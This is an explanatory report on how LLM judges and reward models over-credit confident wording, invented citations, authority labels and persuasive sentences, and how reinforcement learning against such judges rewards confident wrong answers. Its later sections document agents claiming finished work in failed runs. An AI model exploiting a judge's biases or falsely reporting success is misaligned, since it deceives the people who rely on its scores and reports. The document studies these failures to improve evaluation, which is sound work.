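# Credulity in automated judges: how language models are rewarded for confident claims, and how to reward truthful ones

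## Automated judges and what it means for them to be credulous

An automated judge is a language model that evaluates another model's output by giving it a score, choosing between two answers, or marking an answer "correct" or "incorrect". Developers use automated judges to compare models, filter training data and supply the reward from which new models learn. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they often disagree with one another. Older automatic measures compare an output with a fixed reference text, so they work poorly on questions with many acceptable answers. A language model can quickly apply the same written instructions to any number of answers. On many open-ended tasks, its verdicts come close to human ones, according to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026).

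An automated judge mostly works from text, which can contain false claims. The judge is credulous when it gives credit for a claim just because it is stated, or stated confidently. This matters to anyone reading a leaderboard, and it matters much more when a model is trained to raise the judge's scores.

### What a judge receives and returns

An LLM judge is an ordinary large language model (LLM) prompted to evaluate answers. The prompt contains the user's question, one or more answers, the grading criteria and sometimes extra material. You et al. write this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item being evaluated, C is the rest of the context and ŷ is the verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt that asks for reasoning and then a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Another common prompt shows two answers and asks which is better.

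Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's text output with a single score, as *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) describes. They then train it on preference data, which are pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Under the usual statistical model (Bradley–Terry), the chance that answer *a* beats answer *b* is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), and training adjusts the scores r until they fit the recorded choices. The training data determine the criteria, as *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes, so nobody has to write them down, and the model usually gives no explanation for its scores. If the people who marked the pairs tended to prefer confident answers, the scores will favour such answers too, and there is no prompt in which to correct this.

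"Judge" covers both kinds from here on. The model whose outputs the judge scores is the policy.

Judges vary a lot in what they can check an answer against. The easiest case is when the judge has a reference answer, because comparing two texts is easier than knowing the answer. In a sample grader from OpenAI's developer documentation, the judge is told to return 1 if the model's answer matches the reference exactly, 0.5 if the two are somewhat similar in meaning, and 0 otherwise.

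Often no reference exists, and the judge can rely only on what it learned in training. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) gave a 9-billion-parameter judge short factual questions with answers from two untrained policies. At its default threshold, the judge accepted 70–80% of the answers, many of them wrong.

The hardest case is judging the record of an agent, a model that uses tools to do things like edit files, change database entries or operate a web page. The judge reads a log of these actions, which may include the agent's own account of how they went. You et al. point out that the log may lack the deciding evidence because it doesn't include the final state of the files or database, so it can look complete and still be inconsistent with that state. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined 52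 failed runs on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. A generic LLM judge passed 9 of them, and a judge with a purpose-built rubric (a list of specific criteria) still passed 6.

### Right and wrong verdicts

Suppose a policy answers 100 questions and gets half of them right, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The two acceptance rates come from a worked example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

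| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| All answers | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 15 out of 50, or 30%. The judge-truth gap is the difference between the share of all answers that the judge accepts, 60%, and the share that are right, 50%, which is 10 points.

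The gap depends on the policy as well as the judge. If θ is the true share of right answers, the judge accepts a share equal to TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ). For the judge in the table, the two kinds of error cancel at θ = 75%, so a gap of zero doesn't prove that a judge is good. Policies below that level look better than they are (20% right, 42% accepted), and policies above it look worse (90% right, 84% accepted). Lee and colleagues solve the formula for θ to recover the true share from the acceptance rate: θ = (accepted − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which for the table gives (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.5. The correction needs a sample labelled by people, and it works only while TPR and FPR stay the same as in that sample.

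LLM judges err mostly by accepting outputs they should reject. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, cites an LLM judge with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems. For the three best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of errors were wrong answers accepted as correct. The imbalance is largest in *Beyond Consensus* (2025), where judges of feedback on faulty computer programs from schools accepted over 96% of the valid feedback and over 75% of the invalid feedback.

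Some judges, though, are more likely to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi also cite a mathematics reward model that accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects 39% of right ones. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the judge accepted about 4% of wrong answers and rejected about 15% of right ones on legal questions with official answers.

### What counts as credulity

A judge can accept a wrong answer without being credulous. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, give the example of an answer that puts the square root of 36 at 7 because 7 times 7 is 36. A judge that prefers this answer to a correct one has failed at arithmetic, which Zhou and colleagues call a judgment error. They reserve "bias" for verdicts that shift with features irrelevant to the task. Their example of a bias towards assertiveness pairs the plain statement that 0.9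 is greater than 0.11 with the statement that "undoubtedly" 0.11 is greater than 0.9. If the judge gets the comparison right without "undoubtedly" and wrong with it, the fault is bias rather than arithmetic.

Credulity is a judge's tendency to give a claim more credit than the evidence supports because of what the claim asserts or how it is worded. For example, a credulous judge may give credit for an adverb that expresses confidence, an invented citation, or an agent's remark that all the tests passed when the log has no record of any test.

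In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) propose a test for credulity that they call cue invariance. The test holds the evidence X fixed and changes only a cue C that carries no evidence. An invariant judge satisfies P(verdict | X, C) = P(verdict | X), so its verdicts have the same distribution with or without the cue.

Requiring every judge to ignore confident or hedged wording would be a little too strict, because wording is sometimes evidence of correctness. If a policy writes "I'm not sure" mostly when it is wrong, a judge with no reference answer should treat its hedged answers as less likely to be correct. A judge is credulous when it gives "undoubtedly" more weight than the policy's record with that word justifies. In an experiment, the wording is not evidence, because the experimenters insert the cue themselves, regardless of whether the answer is correct.

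Many judges also give different verdicts on the same prompt from one run to the next, so a verdict that changes after the wording changes may have changed by chance. Lukassen and colleagues therefore send each original prompt twice and subtract the share of verdicts that change on plain repetition from the share that change when the cue is present. If 4 verdicts in 100 change on repetition and 15 in 100 change when a fake citation is added, only the difference of 11 points counts as bias.

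*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging over many runs removes random error but leaves systematic error unchanged. Consistent verdicts don't show that a judge is sound, either. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges whose repeated verdicts agree almost perfectly (a reliability coefficient above 0.95) even though they strongly favour whichever answer appears in a certain position.

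Automated judges are also known to favor long answers and attractive formatting. Zhou and colleagues group length and formatting with assertiveness, cited authority and agreement with the user as "superficial quality". Length and formatting are worth treating separately here because they make no claims. The word "undoubtedly" claims that the speaker is certain, and a citation claims that a source supports the statement, and either claim can be false. A developer can offset a preference for length by counting words, but a judge can discount a false claim of certainty only if it has some way to tell whether the claim is true. These features occur together in real answers, so Zhou and colleagues had their rewriting model change the target feature and as little else as possible. For every feature except length, they also dropped pairs in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the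 better one.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces its own attempts at a task instead of copying example answers. Each attempt gets a score, and training adjusts the policy to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a loop that is typical of current practice. For each prompt the policy writes eight answers. The judge scores each from 0 to 9. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each score r with the others in its group:

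A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The quantity A is called the advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The loop then continues with further prompts, here for up to 1,200 steps.

If a simpler judge gives a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and accepts three answers out of eight, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each accepted answer then has an advantage of about +1.29, and each rejected one about −0.77. An accepted answer gets +1.29 even if it is wrong, because nothing in the loop checks whether it is true. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the judge accepts, including false positives. Even a perfect answer key can reward a lucky guess, and OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide tells developers to choose tasks on which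 such a guess will not earn the reward.

Preference training produces the same result in a different way. People compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to their choices, and the policy learns to raise the reward model's score, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this method and a variant in which an AI judge replaces the people, and notes that the policy can then pick up the judge's blind spots. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the labeled pairs.

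The same judge may also score answers in both training and testing. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter policy on 1,204 health prompts, with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scoring its answers against automatically written rubrics. The same Gemini model then graded the trained policy on 500 held-out prompts against expert-written rubrics. The experts' rubrics protect the result against bad criteria, but they offer less protection against a bias in the grader, which could raise scores in both training and testing.

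Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the task better. Wang and colleagues connect it with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Some writers use "reward hacking" only when true performance falls. Neither definition requires the policy to intend to deceive, since optimization selects for whatever scores well.

### The same judge before and after training

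The judge in the table accepts 30% of wrong answers. Suppose this figure is an average, and the judge accepts 60% of the wrong answers that the policy states flatly and 10% of those that it hedges. (It accepts 90% of right answers in either case.) The policy gets 50 questions wrong, stating 20 of its answers flatly and hedging 30. The judge accepts 12 of the flat ones and 3 of the hedged ones, which makes the 15 in the table. In a single evaluation, the only harm is that these 15 wrong answers are counted as right.

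The judge's false-positive rate does not stay fixed during training. On questions the policy cannot answer, the judge accepts its flat attempts six times as often as its hedged ones, so each update makes the policy more likely to answer flatly. Once the policy states all 50 wrong answers flatly, the judge accepts 30 of them. The acceptance rate has risen from 60% to 75% while accuracy has stayed at 50%, so the judge-truth gap has grown from 10 points to 25. The judge has not changed, but its false-positive rate has doubled from 30% to 60% because that rate depends partly on which answers it receives. A developer who applied Lee and colleagues' correction with the old rates would compute (0.75 − 0.3) / 0.6 and wrongly conclude that the policy is now right 75% of the time.

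A judge that accepted 30% of wrong answers at random would not teach the policy any particular wording, because its errors would not depend on wording. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, define random errors as those whose rates stay constant during training, and systematic errors as those whose rates can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them. In one of their experiments, performance collapsed completely under a checker whose false-positive rate started out very low. Learned wording also carries over to new questions unusually easily. Yue and Vance found that when a judge wrongly accepts an answer to one question, the policy mostly memorises it for that question alone, but a grader that rewarded long answers led to longer answers on new questions in all eight runs. They tested length, not confidence, but a policy can use a confident tone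 just as easily on any question.

### Which report pays best

A policy in training is like a speaker whose reward depends on a listener, here the judge. Economists call the report that earns the highest reward, given how the listener responds, the speaker's best reply. We want to know when that report is also the truthful one. In the example above, when an answer might be wrong, the best reply is to state it flatly, however unsure the policy is, because hedging never raises the chance of acceptance and sometimes lowers it.

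The payments in Yue and Vance's experiments allow a sharper calculation, since their policies could also decline to answer. An accepted answer pays 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" pays 0.5. If the policy's answer is right with probability q, answering pays TPR × q + FPR × (1 − q) on average, which beats "I don't know" when

q > (0.5 − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With a perfect answer key the threshold is one half, so the policy does best by answering when it is more likely right than wrong and admitting ignorance otherwise. The judge in the table lowers the threshold to one third. Once training has raised the false-positive rate to 60%, even an answer that is certain to be wrong receives an average reward of at least 0.6, so "I don't know" is never the better choice. Yue and Vance observed much the same with a real judge at its lenient default setting. The policy did not learn to abstain,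 and it gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 from a policy trained with the answer key.

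## How confident, hedged and authoritative wording changes a judge's verdict

Experimenters apply the cue-invariance test of Tapwal and colleagues by changing the tone or stated source of each answer without changing its content, then counting how often the judge's verdict changes.

A second version of an answer that differs only in confidence is hard to write, because some hedges change the claim itself. "The drug may lower blood pressure" is a weaker claim than "the drug lowers blood pressure", so a judge could fairly score them differently. "I'm not sure, but the next prime after 50 is 53" makes the same claim as it would without the hedge, and adds only a remark about the speaker. The cleanest experiments add only remarks of this kind.

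*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a measure called the verdict switch rate. It is the share of items on which the judge's verdict changes when the wording does, in either direction:

verdict switch rate = share of verdicts that go from right to wrong + share that go from wrong to right

A judge's accuracy can stay almost the same while many of its verdicts change, because changes from wrong to right offset changes from right to wrong. When the experimenters added hedges to both of two competing answers, 10.1% of a small judge's verdicts went from right to wrong and 12.0% went from wrong to right. Its accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, but its switch rate, the sum of the two shares, was 22.1%. Unlike the measure used by Lukassen and colleagues, the switch rate includes verdicts that would have changed even if the test had been repeated with the original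 wording.

### Hedges and emphasis in EMBER

The same 2024 paper presented EMBER, a benchmark with two parts. The larger part has 2,000 factual questions, each with a reference answer and an answer from GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o added a phrase of certainty ("I am confident that") or doubt ("I'm not sure, but") to each answer. The phrases came from the 20 most common of each kind in real model output, in proportion to how often models use them, and human annotators corrected any that sounded unnatural. Five judges, all old models by now, then marked the plain, emphatic and hedged versions as correct or incorrect.

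The table gives the percentage of GPT-4's answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Right answers: plain | emphatic | hedged | Wrong answers: plain | emphatic | hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 38.4 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 26.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 8.9 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 11.5 |
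| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 16.7 | 11.4 |

On right answers, four of the five judges accepted the plain version most often, the emphatic version next and the hedged version least. Emphasis never helped a right answer, and it lowered acceptance by as much as 4.9 points. Hedging lowered acceptance by 47.2 points for Llama-3-8B and 19 for GPT-4o. These four judges mainly penalised doubt rather than rewarding emphasis. The fifth, GPT-4-turbo, slightly favoured hedged answers.

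Hedges also made most of the judges reject more wrong answers, which looks like an improvement if one reads only that half of the table. But the judge has simply become stricter with everything. Llama-3-8B accepted 53.2% of wrong answers in plain wording and only 47.8% of right answers with a hedge. If its verdict were a reward, a policy would do better to be wrong and plain than right and hedged. (There were only 156 wrong answers, so differences of a point or two in the right half of the table mean little.)

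The penalty for hedging depends on which system wrote the answer. Hedges lowered Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate for the Bing chatbot's correct answers from 92.4% to 66.6%, and GPT-4o's from 88.9% to 82.3%. Both drops were much smaller than those for GPT-4's correct answers.

In all of these tests the judge had a reference answer in its prompt, so the speaker's stated certainty gave it no useful information. The wording barely affected people given the same task. On a sample of 100 questions, with three annotators for each version, human accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and emphatic answers and 87.0% for hedged ones.

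EMBER's other part has 823 instruction-following items without a reference. The judge sees one correct and one incorrect output, in both orders, and picks the better one each time. With both outputs plain, Llama-3-8B picked the correct one 77.0% of the time. Hedging the incorrect output raised this to 94.1%, and hedging the correct output lowered it to 46.8%. For GPT-4o, the three figures were 93.3%, 96.2% and 88.3%. When the correct output was hedged, Llama-3-8B chose the incorrect one slightly less often if it was emphatic than if it was plain.

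Larger judges were generally steadier, but a judge that is steady on one task may not be on another. Llama-3-70B lost only 3 points on GPT-4's right answers when it had a reference. On open instructions, where both outputs might be good or both bad, it preferred GPT-4o's outputs to those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's outputs. A leaderboard that used this judge would have ranked the weaker model higher because of the hedges.

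### Hedged papers and newer reviewers

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges on much longer texts. They took 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper once in a confident style and once in a hedged style, with instructions not to change the evidence or the scope of the claims. Six LLMs, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed the versions one at a time and rated each from 1 to 10.

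All six models favoured the confident versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the hedged version higher for 6%, with ties on the rest. At an acceptance threshold of 4.5, it would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged version. Gemini 3.5 Flash showed the weakest preference, rating the confident version higher for 36% of papers and the hedged version higher for 27%, but its ratings also varied the most when it reviewed the same paper repeatedly, which can hide an effect.

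These ratios alone do not show that reviewers reward confidence, because the hedged rewrites changed the wording more than the confident ones did. Hedges rose from 1.5 per thousand words in the originals to 13.6 in the hedged versions, while emphatic words rose only from 1.9 to 3.2 in the confident versions. Macharla Vasu and colleagues therefore had the reviewers rate the originals too. All six rated the hedged versions lower than the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions significantly higher. The researchers also edited the rewrites word by word for three of the reviewers. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered all three reviewers' scores. Removing the emphatic words significantly affected only Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores, and adding emphatic words to the hedged versions did not reliably raise scores. This pattern is close to the one EMBER found in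 judges two years older.

A paper full of hedges may really claim less. An automatic check of factual consistency with the original scored the hedged versions 0.895 out of 1 and the confident ones 0.965. Removing hedging and emphatic expressions raised the hedged versions' score to 0.935, so hedge words explain part of the shortfall but perhaps not all of it. A reviewer who reads that a result "appears" to hold has some reason to trust it less, but the reason is weak here because reviewers are supposed to judge a paper by its experiments and numbers, which are unchanged. Rewriting in general does not explain the difference in ratings, since versions in a more native or less native style of English got nearly the same ratings as each other.

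Of the six judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred confident papers most strongly. It also agreed best with human reviewers on the original papers (0.882, compared with 0.835 between human reviewers). Developers usually validate a judge by measuring its agreement with people on ordinary material, but that measure did not reveal the bias.

Developers sometimes build a penalty for doubt into the criteria. The rubric generator in *Rubricon* includes a step that looks for criteria that reward "I don't know" or "data unavailable" over a reasonable assumption and a usable analysis. Its prompt marks as bad a criterion that gives credit for labelling assumed values as assumptions, and replaces it with one that gives credit for stating the assumed value and applying it consistently. The concern is sensible, since an evasive answer can satisfy cautious criteria without helping anyone, but the replacement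 gives no credit for telling readers which numbers are guesses.

### Who is said to have written the answer

A judge may also react to who is said to have written a text. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. After each pair, the prompt stated a source for each text: a human, a human expert, an LLM or an unknown source. The researchers then swapped the labels and compared how often the judge picked the first text.

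On the everyday questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 62% of the time when the labels credited it to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. This 18-point gap fell to 7 points when the labels were "human" and "unknown", and to 4 when they were "human" and "LLM". Labels mattered more for stories, where Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured those labelled as human over those labelled as LLM by 22 points. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges rank sources in the order expert, human, LLM, unknown.

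The upper end of that order is the least certain. Only GPT-4o saw the expert label, only on the everyday questions and only against an unknown source, so no judge ever chose between an expert and an ordinary human. A gap of 4 points is also just four pairs in a hundred. (The paper calls its measure a "verdict shift rate", but it is a difference between two selection rates in which opposite changes cancel, so its numbers aren't comparable with EMBER's switch rates.)

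The judges also gave a short reason for each choice. They cited clarity, fluency or completeness and never mentioned a label, so reading their explanations would not have uncovered the effect. Trusting an expert can be reasonable when a judge can't check the answer, and if a judge had given this as its reason, a developer could have decided whether to allow it.

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) compared people and LLMs as judges of whether online comments contained logical fallacies, and the stated source swayed the people more. EMBER's finding that people disregard hedges came from questions with a reference answer, and it probably shouldn't be generalized to every kind of cue.

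Persuasive wording within an answer can raise the score a judge gives it. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added persuasive sentences to mathematics solutions that contained deliberate errors, without changing the mathematics. All 14 judges gave higher scores as a result, though usually by a few per cent. GPT-4o was the most resistant, but overall, larger models were not much more resistant than smaller ones. Instructions designed to counter the persuasion removed only part of the effect.

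### Citations, and what has changed by 2026

The broadest check on newer judges reuses CALM, a catalogue of twelve judge biases that Jiayi Ye and colleagues published in 2025. CALM covers the effects of answer order, padding, citations, emotional tone, a famous model's name and the claim that most people prefer one answer, among others. Ye and colleagues found that the LLM judges of the time favoured answers with citations.

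Lukassen and colleagues ran nine of the twelve tests on two LLM judges from 2024 and five from 2026. They added eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict and write no text. Most of these are language models fine-tuned for the purpose. They cost a small fraction of what an LLM judge does, which makes them attractive wherever a developer needs very many verdicts. (Reward models are missing from the study because most of the tests need two answers side by side.)

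The table shows how many verdicts in 100 changed because of each cue, after subtracting those that changed on plain repetition.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five LLM judges of 2026 | Eight typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1–6 | 8–24 |
| "Most people prefer" the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 | 3–27 |
| Famous model's name on the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1–6 | 2–21 |
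| Invented citation in the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9–32 | 8–18 |
| Invented citation in the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 | 8–38 |
| Emotional tone in either answer | 17 | 30 | 29–38 | 24–39 |

Among LLM judges, the first three effects have shrunk to almost nothing, but the last three have not, and the effect of a citation in the better answer has grown.

However, the direction of the citation effect has reversed. An invented citation made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose the answer that contained it, but made every other judge in the study less likely to choose it. The median 2026 LLM judge picked the better answer on these items 67% of the time before a citation was added, 89% when the worse answer contained one, and 31% when the better answer did. The judge scored 89% because it was avoiding the citation, not because its judgment had improved.

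Many tests put the cue only in the worse answer, where it would fool a trusting judge. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) gives an example pair about what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The correct answer states plainly that nothing in particular happens. The wrong answer cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." for the claim that phones die. A judge that rejects everything with a citation would get this pair right and look robust, so Lukassen and colleagues added a test with the citation in the better answer.

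Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, found the same effect when judges scored one answer at a time. An irrelevant or incorrect reference lowered GPT-4o's average score from 9.12 to 3.94 out of 10, about as much as a factual error did (4.00). The 3.94 figure calls for some caution because Gao and colleagues report keeping only altered answers that a GPT-4o judge had scored 9 or higher. It is hard to see how such answers could average 3.94 from GPT-4o unless the filter used a different prompt.

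It is reasonable for a judge to mark an answer down if it can detect that a cited source doesn't exist, because fabrication is a fault even in an otherwise correct answer. Lukassen and colleagues make this point about their own results and note that some of their citations were implausible. Their experiment doesn't show whether the judges detected the fakes or penalise citations in general, and only a test with real citations would settle it. Training with a judge that detects fakes discourages fabrication, but if the judge penalises all citations, the policy learns to stop naming its sources. Without a search tool, a judge can do little more than assess whether a reference sounds right.

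Tone had an even larger effect, but one that is harder to interpret. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut the median accuracy of the 2026 LLM judges from 97% to 30%, while rewriting the worse answer in the same way had almost no effect. Both answers in these pairs reached the correct result, and the "worse" one was only less clear. If the emotional rewrite also made the better answer less clear, it may be fair to prefer the other one. Lukassen and colleagues had no human ratings of the rewritten pairs that could separate the effect of tone from that of clarity.

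CALM does not test hedges, so the study cannot show whether judges penalize them less than they did in 2024. The peer-review experiment suggests that the penalty persists, at least for long texts and for models from early 2026.

Typed decision models bring back some of the credulity that LLM judges have lost. Qwen3.8-27B, used as an ordinary LLM judge, changed 6 verdicts in 100 when the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer. Two typed models built on it changed 26 and 27 in 100. One possible cause is that typed models write no explanation. In an example from the study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 dismissed the claim that 90% of people preferred the worse answer in writing before giving its verdict, and a typed model can't do this. But the typed models also differ from the ordinary judge in their fine-tuning and the form of the request, and the experiment doesn't separate these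 causes.

The probabilities from typed models also show shifts that a count of changed verdicts misses. With a citation, a claimed majority, an emotional tone or a swap of the answers' positions, the median typed model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on 19–24% of prompts, about as often as the verdict changed. These shifts don't affect a leaderboard that counts wins, but they all change the reward if a developer uses the probability as the reward.

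Judges usually kept their original verdict when they were confident in it. For most cues, typed models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The exceptions were emotional tone and a citation in the better answer, which overturned even confident verdicts.

### What happens inside the judge

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of judges reading such cues. They first measured how the cues affected scores, using seven judges and 4,500 questions. They added favourable and unfavourable versions of seven cues to each answer. The prestige cue was a label at the start of the answer, either "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:". The bandwagon cue was a note saying that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful, or that 87% had found it unhelpful. The favourable version of the authority cue was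 an academic-style citation.

Unfavourable cues lowered scores far more than favourable ones raised them. On a scale of 1 to 10, the average loss from unfavourable cues ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. The average gain from favourable cues was at most 0.24, and that average excludes two kinds of favourable cue that lowered scores. One of these was the bandwagon note, which said that reviewers were happy with the answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, the judge studied most closely, naming GPT-4 as the source or adding a citation made almost no difference on average, while a note that reviewers were unhappy lowered scores by about 1.6 points.

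A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents what it has read so far as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. Xu and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the end of the prompt with and without the cue, and subtracted one from the other. For each kind of cue, the differences pointed in similar directions, and three to five directions captured most of the variation. The different kinds became easier to tell apart in the later layers. The judge therefore represents a bad reputation and a bad reception differently, rather than as one general impression of low quality.

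A direction that appears whenever scores drop could still be a side effect, so they tested it by steering. They chose one layer, added the direction v to the hidden state h with strength α, and let the judge carry on from there:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α made the judge score an answer without the cue as if the cue were there. When the text did contain the cue, a negative α returned the score to near its original level. Random directions of the same length moved scores at most a tenth as much. The direction for a different cue had less than half the effect of the matching one but several times that of a random one, so the kinds of bias partly overlap.

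This shows that changing the hidden state along these directions is enough to change the score. Xu and colleagues do not claim that cues affect a judge only in this way. They calculated the directions only from cases in which the score had moved by at least two points. They ran the steering tests on three unfavourable cues, so their findings mostly describe how a judge penalises.

The hidden state can also be used to predict bad verdicts. It is easy to detect from it whether a text contains an unfavourable cue, but many cues don't change the score, so it is more useful to predict which ones will lower it. A simple linear predictor based on the directions was tested on three benchmarks that were not used to build it. Given one case with a lowered score and one with a fair score, it identified the lowered one 82% of the time, compared with about 63% for an LLM that read only the text and 50%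 for guessing. The method requires access to the judge's internals, so developers can't use it on judges available only through a company's interface.

Scores did clearly rise with one favourable cue, a sentence at the end of the answer stating that the response had "been carefully revised and professionally refined". The answer was otherwise unchanged, and nothing in the prompt showed that anyone had revised it. On Llama-3.1-8B, this sentence raised scores by about 0.8 points on average, and by more than a point on medical and graduate-level science questions.

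## Claims of finished work, and judges that can check them

A customer asks an airline's automated agent for a refund. The agent says in its last message that it has sent $686 to the customer's card, but the airline's database has no record of a refund. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls it false success when an agent says a task is complete but the state of the environment shows that it is not. An agent that ends with "I'm unable to process this refund" has also failed, but it has reported the failure honestly. A judge that reads only the closing message cannot check whether the agent's claim is true.

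### How often failed runs end in a claim of success

Advani counted false successes in two public collections of agent runs. The larger has 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by eight models including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A program compares each run's final state with the one the task requires, and 1,730 runs failed this check. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's closing message. A run counted as a false success if the message had phrases like "successfully" or "has been", and as an honest failure if it had phrases like "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, went into a third group.

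| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of the failures. False successes made up about 6% of all runs and 36% of failures. Their share of failures was lowest for GPT-5.2, at 13%, and highest for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, at 79%. In its written reasoning, Qwen tended to give reasons why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

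In telecom, the simulated customer can also check the state of the environment, so a false claim is easier to expose. That may be why false success is so rare there. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain of its kind in the collection and has just 15 false successes.

The second collection, from AppWorld, has 1,879 failed runs by coding agents that work with simulated email, payment and shopping apps. These agents write "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's reading of their prose. They wrote "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs. The models are from the GPT-4o generation or older, and Advani kept only the two agent designs (out of four) that ever write "fail". Another 1,042 runs by those two designs stopped without writing either word. If all of those runs count as failures, the share of false successes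 drops to about 49%.

### What judges make of a confident ending

Advani gave about 300 of the tau2-bench runs to five LLM judges and asked them whether the agent had completed the task in each. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, none of which is recent.

The results are in AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. AUROC depends only on how the judge ranks the runs, so a judge can't improve its score just by becoming stricter with all of them.

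No judge scored above 0.65 under any of five prompts. Scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.58 when the prompt was a plain question. Neither a checklist of things to verify nor an instruction to go through the conversation turn by turn made much difference. Even when Advani gave three of the judges the official task specification, including the list of actions the agent should have taken, the best of them scored 0.63.

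Advani attributes this to judges treating a confident closing message as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated the likelihood of failure 0.27 to 0.36 higher when the agent admitted failure than when it claimed completion, regardless of the outcome. Part of this gap is sensible, since an agent's admission that it failed is good evidence that it did. A better test changes the claim and keeps the actions the same. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident reports of success. Acting as judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict to success on 11 of the 45 runs whose original message had explicitly admitted failure.

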